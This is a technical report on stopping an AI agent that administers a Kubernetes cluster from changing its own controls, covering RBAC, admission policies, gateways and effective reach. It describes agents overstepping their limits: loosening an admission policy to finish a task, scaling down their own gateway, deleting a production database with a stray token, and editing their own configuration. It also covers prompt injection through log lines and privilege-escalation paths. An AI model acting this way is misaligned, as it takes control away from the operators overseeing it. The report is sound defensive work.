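# Keeping an AI agent that administers a Kubernetes cluster from changing its own controls

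## The cluster, the agent and the gateway

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs software in containers across a group of computers, called a cluster. A container packages a program with the files it needs, and a Pod, the smallest unit Kubernetes runs, holds one or more containers. The cluster's worker nodes run the Pods, while its control plane determines what should run where and keeps a record of the cluster's state. The Kubernetes documentation lists the control plane's main parts as the API server, through which people and programs read and change the cluster; etcd, the datastore behind it; the scheduler, which assigns each new Pod to a node; and a manager for the built-in controllers. A controller is a program that continually compares what is running with the desired state on record and corrects any difference.

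Administering a cluster therefore mostly means editing records. An engineer who wants three copies of a web service writes an object called a Deployment, which contains the number three and a template for the Pods, and controllers create the Pods. Operations teams have begun to give some of this work to AI agents. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes the usual operations agent as a program that runs in a cluster and receives a task from a person or an alert, lets a large language model choose a tool, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats until the model judges the task done. A reviewer can tell what a controller will do by reading its code, but cannot do this with an agent, because its behaviour also depends on a model, a prompt and every log line or ticket that it reads along the way.

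A tool here is a named operation with arguments, such as listing the Pods in one part of the cluster. The model only produces the request, and ordinary software carries it out. That software is often a tool server, a program that holds credentials and performs a fixed set of operations for the agent. An agent gateway may sit in front of the tool servers. The agent receives tasks or calls tools through this gateway, which authenticates the calls, permits or refuses them, and logs them. Many agents and tool servers communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for discovering and calling tools.

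### One restart, from tool call to new Pods

Podala Narasimha's worked example starts with an alert that error rates are rising for a service called checkout in the namespace prod-payments. A namespace is a named division of a cluster. Each Deployment, Pod and Secret (an object that stores passwords and keys) belongs to exactly one namespace. Cluster-scoped objects, including nodes, the namespaces themselves and policies that apply to the whole cluster, belong to none.

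The agent reads recent logs and metrics and proposes a restart. Its tool call specifies the operation, namespace and Deployment. The gateway identifies the calling agent and whom it is acting for, then sends the tool name and arguments to a policy engine. The policy requires a human decision because the namespace begins with "prod-", so the gateway holds the call until an on-call engineer approves that exact request. The gateway then forwards the call to the tool server.

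Kubernetes has no "restart" operation for a Deployment, so the standard command, kubectl rollout restart, patches the Deployment's Pod template with an annotation that contains the current time, as Kubernetes' *Well-Known Labels, Annotations and Taints* documents. A tool server that restarts a Deployment in the usual way sends the same patch. The API server therefore receives the request as an edit to a stored object, and the request has to pass the three checks that Kubernetes' *Security* documentation describes: authentication, authorization and admission control.

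Authentication establishes who is making a request. People usually have accounts outside the cluster, while software uses a service account, a Kubernetes identity that belongs to a namespace. If a Pod's author doesn't name a service account, the Pod gets the namespace's default one, which can do very little until someone grants it more permissions. Kubernetes gives the Pod a signed token for its account, and since version 1.22 that token has been short-lived and has rotated automatically. The API server checks the token's signature, expiry time and intended audience. It also checks that the token's Pod still exists, so deleting the Pod invalidates the token. A request that fails authentication gets HTTP status 401. A request that passes is identified from then on by a name, such as system:serviceaccount:tools:k8s-server for the account k8s-server in the namespace tools. The later checks use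 that name and its groups, but don't receive the agent's reasons for wanting the restart.

Authorization asks whether that name may perform this verb on this kind of object in this place. Most clusters answer with role-based access control (RBAC). An administrator writes a role, which lists permissions, and a binding, which gives the role to someone. For the restart, these two objects would be enough:

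```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: prod-payments
  name: restarter
rules:
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  verbs: ["get", "patch"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  namespace: prod-payments
  name: restarter-for-tool-server
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
  name: k8s-server
  namespace: tools
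roleRef:
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
  kind: Role
  name: restarter
```

Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes two kinds of role and two kinds of binding. A Role belongs to one namespace and can grant permissions only there. A ClusterRole belongs to no namespace and can also cover cluster-scoped objects such as nodes. A RoleBinding grants a ClusterRole's permissions only within the binding's own namespace, while a ClusterRoleBinding grants them in every namespace and over cluster-scoped objects. Knowing what an account can do therefore requires reading its bindings as well as its roles. For example, a ClusterRole that allows reading Secrets may give access to those in one development namespace or in the whole cluster, depending on the binding.

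RBAC rules can grant permissions but not deny them, so an administrator limits an account by leaving permissions out. If no authorizer grants a request, the API server returns status 403. RBAC verbs are also coarse, so the "patch" permission in the example would allow a patch that changes the container image as well as one that writes a date.

Admission control checks the content of a request. RBAC checks whether someone may patch a Deployment, while an admission controller can examine the Deployment as it would be after the patch and reject or modify the request. Podala Narasimha gives a sample policy that lets agents change the number of copies of a service but not set it to zero. Policies of that type, called ValidatingAdmissionPolicies, are short expressions that the API server evaluates itself. Other admission checks run as webhooks, which are separate services that the API server calls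 for a decision. Where a cluster has several authorizers, approval from one is enough, but a rejection from any admission controller ends the request. Admission control does not apply to plain reads.

The API server then validates the object's form and writes it to etcd. If the administrator has configured an audit log, it records who asked for what. The tool server gets a success message at this point, before any Pod has changed.

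The Deployment controller then starts a rollout. According to Kubernetes' *Deployments*, it does this if and only if the Pod template has changed, so writing a date into the template is enough. The controller creates a new ReplicaSet, an object that keeps a set number of identical Pods running, and scales it up while scaling the old one down. By default, it keeps at least 75 percent of the desired number of Pods available and never runs more than 125 percent of that number. The scheduler places the new Pods and the nodes start them. The built-in controllers do all this under their own service accounts, so the tool server needed permission only to edit the Deployment, not to create or delete Pods.

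CNCF's *A production internals guide verified against Kubernetes 1.35 GA* (2026), from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, points out that engineers use "restart" for four different events. After a rollout like this one, the Pods are new objects with new addresses and a restart count of zero. When a container crashes and comes back, the Pod stays the same and its restart count goes up by one. The distinction matters when designing a boundary because different kinds of restart need different permissions. A tool labelled "restart" may patch a Deployment, or it may delete a Pod and rely on a controller to replace it, and each permission has its own consequences.

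### The same change by way of Git

Many teams avoid writing to the API server directly by using GitOps, in which files in a Git repository describe the cluster and a controller such as Argo CD or Flux continually applies them. The agent proposes a change by opening a pull request, a person reviews and merges it, and the GitOps controller writes the change to the cluster. The request passes the same three checks as before, but it is made under the controller's identity, so the agent needs no write permission in the cluster. The agent does need write access to the repository, and the rules about who may merge matter as much as any role.

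Direct writes to the cluster can conflict with GitOps. A restart patch, for example, adds a date to the cluster that isn't in Git. Stakater's *Annotation Reference*, the manual for a tool that reloads workloads when their configuration changes, warns that GitOps tools may report such a patch to a Pod template as drift, meaning a difference between the files and the cluster. Drift reports can also reveal changes to permissions. InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* describes a diagnostic agent in production with four levels of trust across three environments, which makes twelve sets of permissions, all stored in Git. If an administrator widens the agent's role during an incident and forgets to undo it, the team relies on Argo CD to detect the change.

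### Who holds the credential

The restart above went through a tool server. Plenty of agents work more directly and hold the cluster credential themselves.

InfoQ's agent is an example. Each investigation runs as a Job, a workload that runs once and ends, under a service account that matches the agent's current level of trust. The agent's container also receives short-lived credentials for four or five domains, including logs and network monitoring. The arrangement is simple, and every request reaches the API server under the agent's own account. But anyone or anything that controls the container or misleads the model inside it can use everything the container holds. A gateway adds little here, because an agent with a token and a network route to the API server can bypass the gateway and call the server directly.

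Podala Narasimha proposes giving the agent's Pod no network route to the API server and no cluster credential. Tool servers behind the gateway would have both, and each would have a service account with only the permissions its operations need. The agent could then perform only the operations that the tools offer, with arguments that the gateway accepts.

The second arrangement looks like the better default for an agent that makes changes, though the case for it rests on design reasoning and the paper reports no measurements. It also has drawbacks. The API server's audit log now records the tool server's name, so an investigator has to match that log against the gateway's to learn which agent or person was behind a change. A tool server with broad permissions can become a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone uses to do things they lack the authority to do themselves. And a token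 leaked from a tool server works without the gateway, so Podala Narasimha wants some of the gateway's rules repeated at the API server.

### Two things called "the control plane"

In Kubernetes, the control plane is the API server, etcd, the scheduler and the controllers, but people who run agents often use the term for the gateway, with its policies and approval queue. A promise that an agent "cannot touch the control plane" may refer to either, and restrictions that protect one can leave the other unprotected.

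Kubernetes treats the two differently. An agent gateway is usually an ordinary workload. OpenClaw's *Kubernetes* guide describes a minimal installation of that agent software, which runs the gateway in a Deployment with a single Pod. The initial configuration is in a ConfigMap (an object for settings that are not secret), the working copy is on a storage volume, and the gateway's token is in a Secret. Everything is in one namespace, and nothing is cluster-scoped. Nothing built into the API server marks this Deployment as more important than checkout, so an agent allowed to restart Deployments in that namespace can restart its own gateway.

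Podala Narasimha's sample artifacts show how easily the two meanings diverge. According to its error message, one admission policy keeps agents out of "control-plane or agent namespaces", but its rule covers only namespaces whose names begin with "kube-" and the one named "agents". A sample network policy in the same paper places the gateway in a third namespace, agentgateway-system, which the admission rule as printed does not cover. A reader who relied on the error message would believe that the policy protected the gateway, although RBAC might still keep the agent out, and the paper presents its policies as illustrations.

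This report uses "cluster control plane" for the Kubernetes components and "protected components" for anything that, if changed, would affect what the agent may do or whether people can stop it. The protected components include the cluster control plane, the gateway, the tool servers, the agent's roles and bindings, the admission policies, and the Git repository where a team keeps any of these.

### Instructions and permissions

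Most agents start with a system prompt, which is text the operator places before every task. The operator can use it to tell the agent never to modify its gateway, and a good model will nearly always comply. But the model reads this instruction along with everything else in its context, and the instruction only makes it less likely to choose certain actions. Permissions are enforced outside the model. If the service account has no right to patch Deployments in the gateway's namespace, the API server returns a 403 error whatever the model has concluded. In InfoQ's system, for example, the agent's code requests the same credentials at every level of trust, and the credential store grants or refuses them according to the level.

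Prompt injection means placing instructions in material an agent will read, such as a log line, a ticket or a tool's description, so that the model treats them as part of its task. In one of Podala Narasimha's scenarios, an attacker who controls a single workload uses a log line to tell any agent that reads it to scale checkout down to zero.

Podala Narasimha therefore assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent's choice of tools and arguments, and requires every safeguard to hold even then. The requirement makes sense even if the agent reads only a company's own logs and even if models get better at resisting injection, as Podala Narasimha concedes they are, because an agent can also do damage by mistake. Suppose checkout keeps failing because a database it depends on is down. An agent that misreads the symptoms restarts checkout, sees no improvement, and restarts it again, making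 the outage worse. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice because they need no adversary, but gives no incident counts to support that ranking. Whichever is more common, the API server cannot tell mistakes from attacks, because a mistaken patch and a malicious one can be the same request from the same account.

Permissions determine which actions the agent can take but don't help judge whether an action is wise, so a role that allows one restart also allows forty. To guard against unwise actions that the role permits, the operator has to rely on the prompt, a person's approval, or a gateway limit on how often the agent can act.

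## How the agent comes to manage its own constraints

An agent can gain control over its own limits without anyone deciding to give it that control. Suppose a platform team uses a ClusterRoleBinding to let its agent patch Deployments in every namespace, because the agent administers the cluster. Months later, the team installs an agent gateway on the same cluster, in a new namespace. The binding also covers namespaces created after it, so the agent can patch the gateway's Deployment as soon as it exists. The agent's role hasn't changed, and someone reviewing the change that added the gateway would see nothing in it about the agent's permissions.

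An arrangement like this can go wrong in two ways. In an *authority loop*, the agent can alter something that limits it, such as its role, an admission policy or the gateway's rules, so its permissions can grow while everything keeps running. In an *availability loop*, the agent can break something that it or its supervisors would need to repair the damage, which can make permissions unusable without changing them. A team that removes one of these loops may still have the other.

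### A policy in the way of a deployment

Say a team asks its agent to clean up failed rollouts in staging. Nine Deployments are stuck because an admission policy rejects Pods that set no memory limit. The agent could add a limit to each Deployment, but it would have to work out sensible figures for nine unfamiliar programs. Instead, it changes one line, switching the policy's setting from "deny" to "warn", and all nine services start within minutes. It then truthfully reports that it has cleared the failed rollouts.

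The API server accepts the edit if the agent's account may update admission policies, because nothing marks it as a change to the agent's own limits, even though the policy applied to the agent as well as the developers. The policy is also a cluster-scoped object, so production loses the rule too unless the team restricted the policy to staging. The edit may also relax other rules. The sample policy in Podala Narasimha's paper uses one setting to stop agents from editing certain namespaces, deleting workloads and scaling them to zero, so anyone who relaxes that setting to get past one rule relaxes all three. The remedy is to withhold write access to a policy from every identity it is meant to limit.

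The looser policy stays in place after the task ends. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a general problem with agents that install plugins, register tool servers or modify their own prompts. The agent's configuration may change between its approval and its next call, so the approval no longer describes the program that is running. The Kubernetes API server checks an account's current permissions at each request, so a new permission applies to the next request, even if the account's token was issued before the change.

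The paper suggests tying an agent's credentials to a cryptographic fingerprint of its system prompt, model, tools and memory. Any change would void the credentials and require a new approval. This might work well for the tools and the model, but memory changes with almost every task, so a strict version would require people to reapprove the agent almost as often. The fingerprint also would not change after the edit in the staging example, because the admission policy is part of the cluster's configuration, not the agent's.

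### A gateway that stops in mid-task

For the availability loop, suppose the agent's task is to free capacity. The agent works through a list of quiet services, cuts each to fewer copies, watches the error rate and restores any service that suffers. The list includes the gateway, which is a Deployment with one Pod and little traffic. The agent asks to scale it to zero copies. The request travels through the gateway to a tool server and on to the API server, which stores the new number, and a controller removes the Pod. The agent's next call gets no answer because the gateway is gone. If errors then rise in a service that the agent has just cut from ten copies to two, the agent cannot restore the other eight.

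Kubernetes' self-repair won't bring the gateway back. If the gateway's Pod had crashed, the cluster would have restarted it. But controllers maintain the number of Pods on record, which is now zero, so they will keep the gateway off until somebody changes that number.

A restart is usually milder than a scale-down. By default, a Deployment with one Pod starts the replacement before stopping the original, so the agent loses its open connections and perhaps any approvals the gateway held only in memory. Some Deployments stop the old Pod first, often because only one Pod at a time can use their storage volume. A restart then causes an outage until the new Pod is ready, and the outage continues if that Pod fails to start.

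The consequences of switching off the gateway also depend on who holds the cluster credential. If only the tool servers hold credentials, the agent stops with its work half done and an engineer has to finish it by hand. If the agent has its own token and a route to the API server, it can keep working without the gateway's approvals, rate limits and log, so the outage also increases its authority.

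Supervisors lose some of their means of stopping an agent if the API server or the gateway fails. Podala Narasimha's procedure is to revoke the agent's identity, scale it to zero, isolate it from the network and end its gateway sessions. Most of those steps are writes to the API server, and the last needs a working gateway. The paper's defence against an agent that keeps restarting a failing service also depends partly on the gateway. It combines a budget of changes per object, a circuit breaker that hands the incident to a person after repeated failures, and a rate limit in the gateway. If the agent keeps restarting the gateway itself, any count the gateway holds in memory resets to zero each time. An agent can also affect its own controls through Git, for example by deleting the root configuration from which a GitOps controller installs everything else.

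### The outage of December 2024

Human engineers ran into availability loops before agents did any of this work. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services were down or badly degraded for more than four hours. OpenAI's post-mortem, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, traces the outage to a new telemetry (measurement-collecting) service that engineers had rolled out across hundreds of Kubernetes clusters. Its configuration made every node send resource-intensive requests to the API server, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. Thousands of nodes sent these requests at once and overwhelmed the API servers in most of the large clusters.

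Programs already running can mostly continue without the API server, but OpenAI's services found one another through DNS, which turns names into network addresses. DNS inside the clusters depended on the API server. Each node cached recent DNS answers, which hid the fault for about twenty minutes while the rollout continued. As the cached answers expired, services could no longer find one another, and the new lookups added to the load on the control plane.

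Alerts fired at 3:13 p.m., and by 3:16, when customers began to see problems, engineers had identified the telemetry service as the cause. To remove it, they had to send a request to the API server, which was too overloaded by the telemetry to accept one. OpenAI calls this the "locked out effect". The engineers regained access by simultaneously reducing the size of the clusters, blocking network access to the administrative interfaces, and giving the API servers more capacity. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, eighty minutes after the diagnosis, and the last at 7:38. OpenAI had no emergency route to an overloaded API server at the time and promised to build one.

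An agent on those clusters would have been poorly placed to fix the outage, because it would have needed the same API server to make the fix and probably the same DNS to find its gateway and its model. It might well have caused the outage too, because the change looked safe. OpenAI had tested the telemetry service in a staging cluster and found no problem, since the fault appeared only in clusters above a certain size.

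The telemetry service also caused its damage without changing a role, a policy or any other control. Stopping an agent from editing the protected components therefore doesn't fully remove the availability loop, because an agent that can start a program on every node may be able to overload the API server without permission to change it.

### Kiro and PocketOS

People discussing agent permissions often cite two incidents involving AI coding agents. The companies involved dispute parts of the accounts given by the press and a customer.

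The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report about Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. In mid-December 2025, according to four people who spoke to the newspaper, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, and the interruption lasted thirteen hours. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that the company would normally have required.

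Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the interruption was brief, affected one service (a tool for viewing cloud costs) in one of 39 regions, and led no customers to contact the company. In the reply, Amazon didn't say how long the interruption lasted or mention the decision to delete the environment. It also said the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS was entirely false. Amazon had told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts.

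Outsiders can't easily settle what was to blame, because the newspaper relied on unnamed employees and Amazon had a product to defend. But both accounts agree that the role in use allowed more than anyone intended, and Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access. Amazon argues that a person or any other tool could have done the same damage with that role. That seems right, and it is a reason to fix the role whether or not the tool was at fault.

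The PocketOS incident shows how backups can be lost along with the data they protect. PocketOS sells software to car rental firms and kept its database with Railway, a hosting company. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted that database on 24 April 2026. The agent was the editor Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found a Railway token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and hadn't known that it could also delete volumes. The agent used it to delete the production volume, which also held the backups, in a single call. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and its customers spent Saturday handling pick-ups without their recent bookings.

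Crane wrote his post before Railway had recovered the data. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab agrees that the token covered the entire account and that the API deleted the volume at once, although users could undo the same action in Railway's dashboard for 48 hours. He adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site. The deletion had cascaded to the backup records, which made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway has since restored the data, which Crane confirmed on 27 April, as Tom's Hardware reported. The agent did not destroy every backup, contrary to the common version of the story, but the backups PocketOS could see did disappear with the data, and the company could not recover the rest itself.

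Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account. Railway's Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway now also delays deletions made through the API by 48 hours, and it delays the deletion of backups.

A team can repeat the PocketOS arrangement with its cluster's controls. It may keep the only copy of its admission policies in the cluster that enforces them, or store the gateway's log on a volume in a namespace where the agent can delete volumes. Storing them this way protects them from a failed disk but not from the agent.

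No agent rewrote its own controls in either incident. Kiro used a role the engineer already had. The agent at PocketOS used a token it should never have been able to reach, but the token's permissions did not change. Neither company said in its account that the system ran on Kubernetes. The incidents support the case for narrow credentials and separate backups, but they are weak evidence about authority loops.

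### A documented case of an agent widening its limits

Better evidence comes from outside Kubernetes. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) studies Dispach, a program that runs agents and gives each one a tool for editing its own configuration file. In the incident that prompted the study, a user asked an agent to create a file, but the agent's settings didn't let it write to the user's home directory. Although nobody had asked it to widen its access, the agent added the home directory to the locations its settings allowed and created the file.

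One experiment tested how often a model changes its own limits, using twelve requests that could lead it to change a protected setting. Six named the change outright. The other six gave only a goal, such as making the agent reachable from a laptop on the same wifi, where the shortest route was to loosen a limit. A frontier model received each request six times with no safeguard in place, and in 25 of the 72 cases it saved a change to its own limits. The user had named the setting in 17 of those cases and had given only a goal in the other eight. Those eight include five of the six attempts at the wifi request, in which the model opened the agent's interface to the local network.

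Every request told the agent that it could change its settings, and the study describes the results as compliance, not initiative. The original incident didn't recur in 24 further attempts with the same model. The study used only six wordings of each type, so the 35 percent rate is weak evidence of how often an agent would do this in ordinary use. The study does show that a model can loosen its own limits while pursuing a harmless goal, even when there is no attacker and the request doesn't mention the limit.

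Whether a written instruction stops the model from changing protected settings depends partly on how users phrase their requests. When the prompt listed the protected settings by name, the model made none of the changes that users asked for by name, but it still changed protected settings in 10 of the 36 cases where users described a goal. When the prompt instead described the forbidden effects, the model made no protected changes when users described a goal, but it made them in 19 of 36 cases when users named the setting. With both instructions in the prompt, the model still saved 4 protected changes in 36 cases. When a check in the tool's code refused changes to protected settings regardless of the request, none got through in 167 cases across two models, although the models attempted them in 65 of those cases.

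That check works only inside the one tool. Hossain and Mahmud warn that an agent with shell access can rewrite the configuration file directly. Similarly, an agent can bypass a Kubernetes gateway if it holds its own cluster credential.

### What the defender has to trust

A threat model states what an attacker can do and which parts of a system the defender relies on. Podala Narasimha's covers five sources of trouble: hostile text in something the agent reads, a malicious or compromised tool server, harmful code that the agent writes as a result, a user who tries to exceed their own authority through the agent, and plain error with no adversary. In every case, the paper treats the agent as fully under an attacker's control. This is a design assumption, not a prediction, but it has become easier to defend. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that in 2026 OpenAI, Google, Meta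 and Anthropic each acknowledged that models had accessed real systems without authorization. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, though in none of them did an agent effectively disable a monitor.

The trusted components in the paper are the cluster control plane, the nodes' kernels and container runtime, the policy engines, the gateway and the identity provider. The model, the agent's process, and anything the agent reads or writes are untrusted.

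These two assumptions are compatible only if the agent cannot write to anything on the trusted list. The attacker is assumed to control the agent, so if the agent can edit the gateway's rules, the attacker can too, and the gateway gives no protection. The paper's argument that an attack has to get past several independent checks also fails if one identity can rewrite all the checks. A defender therefore has to find out what the agent can change in each cluster before trusting its gateway and policy engines.

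Podala Narasimha's design limits an agent's control over its own constraints by giving it roles in individual namespaces and no write access across the cluster, so it can't change cluster-scoped admission policies. On the large managed Kubernetes services, a service account can also be linked to a cloud identity with permissions over storage, networks or the cluster itself. Podala Narasimha wants the platform team to own that link, so that an agent with write access to its own namespace can't widen its cloud permissions by editing the service account.

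The paper does not list tool servers as trusted, and its threat model allows an attacker to run one or take one over. Yet in the paper's recommended design, the tool servers hold the cluster credentials and the agent holds none. An agent that cannot write to the gateway's namespace can still ask a tool server with write access to make the change. A defender therefore has to count everything the tool servers will change on the agent's behalf, as well as what the agent can change directly.

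Every new safeguard also needs protection. According to the paper, policy engines join the trusted computing base, the set of components whose failure undermines the rest. A team that installs a policy engine to restrain its agent must also keep the engine's Deployment, configuration and service account out of the agent's reach.

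## Listing what constrains the agent and deciding where it runs

To keep an agent from changing its own controls, a team first needs a complete list of what limits or stops the agent. The agent's role and the gateway are obvious entries, but a namespace label or a repository's merge rules can matter just as much. This inventory of protected components differs from Podala Narasimha's list of assets at risk, which covers roughly what an attacker might want to steal or damage: workloads and their configuration, credentials, confidential data, the agent's memory and the audit trail.

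### The inventory

One way to draw up the list is to trace two events. Take a single write, such as the restart of checkout, and note everything that could have refused, held or recorded it. Then take an emergency stop and note everything an engineer would use to carry it out, including the alert and the login. For each item, add where its settings are, which identity it runs under and what it needs in order to start. DNS, nodes and the image registry usually turn up only at this last stage. A typical result looks like this:

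| Protected component | What a change to it could undo |
|---|---|
| Gateway, tool servers and their settings | Approvals, refusals, rate limits and the record of who asked for what |
| The agent's own workload and service account | Its prompt, its list of tools, its container's isolation, and the account name that other rules look for |
| Roles and bindings | The limits on which requests the API server accepts from the agent or its tool servers |
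| Admission policies, webhooks and the programs behind them | Every limit on the content of a change |
| Namespace objects and their labels | Security and network rules that select namespaces by label |
| GitOps controller, repository and merge rules | Human review, and then anything the controller can write |
| Secret stores | The credentials of the gateway and tool servers |
| Cloud identity bindings | The limits on cloud storage, networks and the clusters themselves |
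| Network policies and the network plugin | The rule that the agent can reach the cluster only through the gateway |
| DNS | Everyone's ability to find the gateway, and network rules based on host names |
| Nodes | The separation between Pods on one machine, and the capacity the gateway runs on |
| Quotas | The cap on how many objects an account can create |
| Image registry | Confidence that the gateway and tool servers run the code people reviewed |
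| Audit logs | Any later account of who changed what |
| Means of stopping the agent: alerts, on-call logins, emergency credentials, backups | People's ability to step in and recover |

Several rows are easy to fill in wrongly, including the one for the gateway's settings, which may not be where the Git repository suggests. In a home cluster that runs OpenClaw, described on a page of the same name, anything saved on the agent's storage volume overrides the read-only ConfigMaps, and the gateway's token and network binding exist only on the volume. Protecting only the ConfigMaps would therefore secure a copy that the gateway may no longer use.

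Admission policies are ordinary API objects, so anyone with the right permission can delete them. Policies created through the API can't prevent this, because Kubernetes doesn't apply them to changes in admission configuration. If it did, a faulty policy could block its own repair. In version 1.36, Kubernetes (2026) introduced policies that the API server reads from files on disk before it serves any requests. These can block the deletion of policies created through the API. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* lists the feature as alpha and disabled by default. A team that uses it has to add the files to the inventory, along with whatever distributes them. The developers suggest distributing them through mounted ConfigMaps, but a ConfigMap is also an API object, so anyone who can edit it could change the policies.

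The program behind a webhook needs its own entry in the list. If it stops, the API server by default rejects the requests it would have checked, which can block repairs. One field can be changed to let those requests through unchecked, which can remove a limit on the agent. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes two ways that webhooks can fail to restart. A webhook that checks its own Pods can reject their replacements after a node fails, and if two webhooks check each other's Pods and both go down, neither can start.

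The GitOps row may be the most important in the table. Argo CD has cluster-administrator-level access by default, and its *App Sync Using Impersonation* warns that attackers who compromise Argo CD easily gain the same access. According to Red Hat's *Declarative cluster configuration*, anyone who can access the namespace of an Argo CD instance with cluster-wide permissions can become a cluster administrator. The repository needs similar protection, and Argo CD's *Cluster Bootstrapping* recommends that only administrators have push access to the one that defines all the other applications. According to Argo CD Operator's *Custom Roles*, labelling a namespace as managed by Argo CD gives the controller administrator's rights there, which let its users change network policies.

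Some entries in the inventory are outside the cluster. The link between a service account and a cloud identity may be an association or a role's trust policy on Amazon's service, a federated credential on Microsoft's, or a cloud permission policy on Google's. Podala Narasimha points out that where the link is stored determines which team controls it, so the inventory should give each entry's owner as well as its location.

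### A cluster with 13 namespaces

Suppose a shop runs a cluster with 13 namespaces, which will serve as the example from here on. Eight of them hold applications. Payments, orders, catalogue and accounts each have a production namespace and a staging one, with names such as prod-payments and staging-orders. The other five are protected:

- kube-system holds cluster DNS, the network plugin and other add-ons.
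- agents holds the agent's Pod and its service account.
- agent-gateway holds the gateway, the tool servers and their service accounts.
- gitops holds Argo CD.
- policy holds the policy engine and its webhooks.

Kubernetes also creates the namespaces default, kube-public and kube-node-lease in every cluster. They hold no workloads here and the agent gets no permissions in them, so the count excludes them. The secret vault and the log store are outside the cluster.

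The agent has no cluster credential and acts through a tool server whose service account is k8s-server. That account may read and patch Deployments in the eight application namespaces and has no other permissions.

The five protected namespaces don't contain everything in the inventory. Nodes, ClusterRoles, admission policies and Namespace objects are cluster-scoped. Other protected components are in the application namespaces. For example, prod-payments contains its own network policies and the binding that gives k8s-server its permissions there. An account with full rights in prod-payments could replace that binding without writing to any of the five protected namespaces.

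### Effective reach

An account's roles show what it can do directly. Its effective reach is everything it can do once the other identities and permissions it can obtain are counted, and a defender can work it out by repeating one step:

1. List every permission that the account's bindings grant, including those it has as a member of a group.
2. For each permission on the list, find the other identities it allows the holder to use, and add their permissions.
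3. Repeat the second step for whatever is new, until a pass adds nothing.

A cluster has a finite number of identities, so the process always ends. The boundary holds if the final list contains no write to a protected component.

An agent can use another identity by running a Pod under it, obtaining its token or impersonating it. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* notes that permission to create workloads in a namespace also grants the API access of every service account there. Some permissions let the holder change roles directly, which is already a write to a protected component, so the calculation can stop once it finds one of them.

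A holder can also use a program that acts on what the holder writes or asks for. Examples include tool servers, GitOps controllers and operators (controllers that manage a particular application, such as a database). *Breaking the Bulkhead* (2025) argues that operators usually have substantial permissions across namespaces, and that unsafe practices in an operator can expose those permissions to misuse even after someone has cut them to the minimum. A defender adds to the holder's reach what the program will do for the holder, which may be much less than the program's account allows. For example, a tool server that only restarts Deployments adds restarts to the agent's reach. But an attacker may take over the tool server, so it is worth repeating the calculation starting from the tool server's own account.

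For the shop, that means starting with k8s-server. Its bindings cover Deployments in the eight application namespaces, and none of those Deployments is a protected component.

A patch can change which service account a Deployment's Pods run under, so the second step adds every service account in the eight namespaces. Most of these can do nothing. But `staging-orders` has a `backup` account, which somebody once allowed to read Secrets across the cluster so a nightly job could copy them. The list now includes reading every Secret in the cluster, but still no write to a protected component.

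One of the Secrets, in the policy namespace, holds a long-lived token from an old installation. The token belongs to the account that installs admission policies. The third step adds that account's permissions, including the right to change and delete the policies, so the boundary doesn't hold. A reviewer who read only the role of k8s-server would have missed this problem.

Deleting the old token would be a quick fix, but the backup service account could still read all the other Secrets, including any that hold the gateway's credentials. An admission rule could stop k8s-server from changing a Deployment's service account, but if a Deployment already ran under backup, k8s-server could still patch it to run a different program. Moving backup and its job into a protected namespace is better, because no account among the applications would then have cluster-wide access. The next calculation would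 then end with only the eight namespaces, provided those namespaces reject Pods that request access to their node and contain no Secrets with credentials for the repository or the cloud account.

The test barely covers load, which disabled OpenAI's API servers. An account with narrow access may still create enough objects to overload an API server. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*, a guide to sharing a cluster among groups that may not trust one another, suggests quotas on the number of objects. It also says the API server can give some callers priority and make the others wait when it is busy.

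### Four places to run the agent and its gateway

Roles can limit what an agent does to its gateway, but the agent and gateway may also depend on the same machines, API server or cloud account. Where they run determines how much infrastructure they share with the workloads the agent administers.

| Placement | Loops it removes | Loops it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and gateway in one namespace | None | All | Lowest |
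| Separate namespaces | Those that depend on permissions within one namespace | Cluster-wide permissions; shared nodes, API server and DNS | Almost no extra resources, but more roles and network policies to maintain |
| Separate namespaces on separate nodes | Also those that depend on a shared machine, such as a container escape or exhausted memory | Cluster-wide permissions; shared API server and DNS | Spare capacity, and rules for placing Pods |
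| Separate management cluster or hosted service | Those in which the gateway depends on the administered cluster's API server, nodes or DNS | Shared cloud account, repository and identity provider; roles and policies in the administered cluster | A second cluster to run, or a vendor to trust |

Two home clusters show how easily people arrive at the first placement. *OpenClaw* documents one where the agent and gateway run in one namespace, under a role that can restart workloads, manage Pods and patch nodes anywhere in the cluster. The role also covers the agent's own namespace. The agent's container is well hardened, with no root user and a read-only filesystem, which makes it harder to break out of but doesn't affect which requests the API server accepts.

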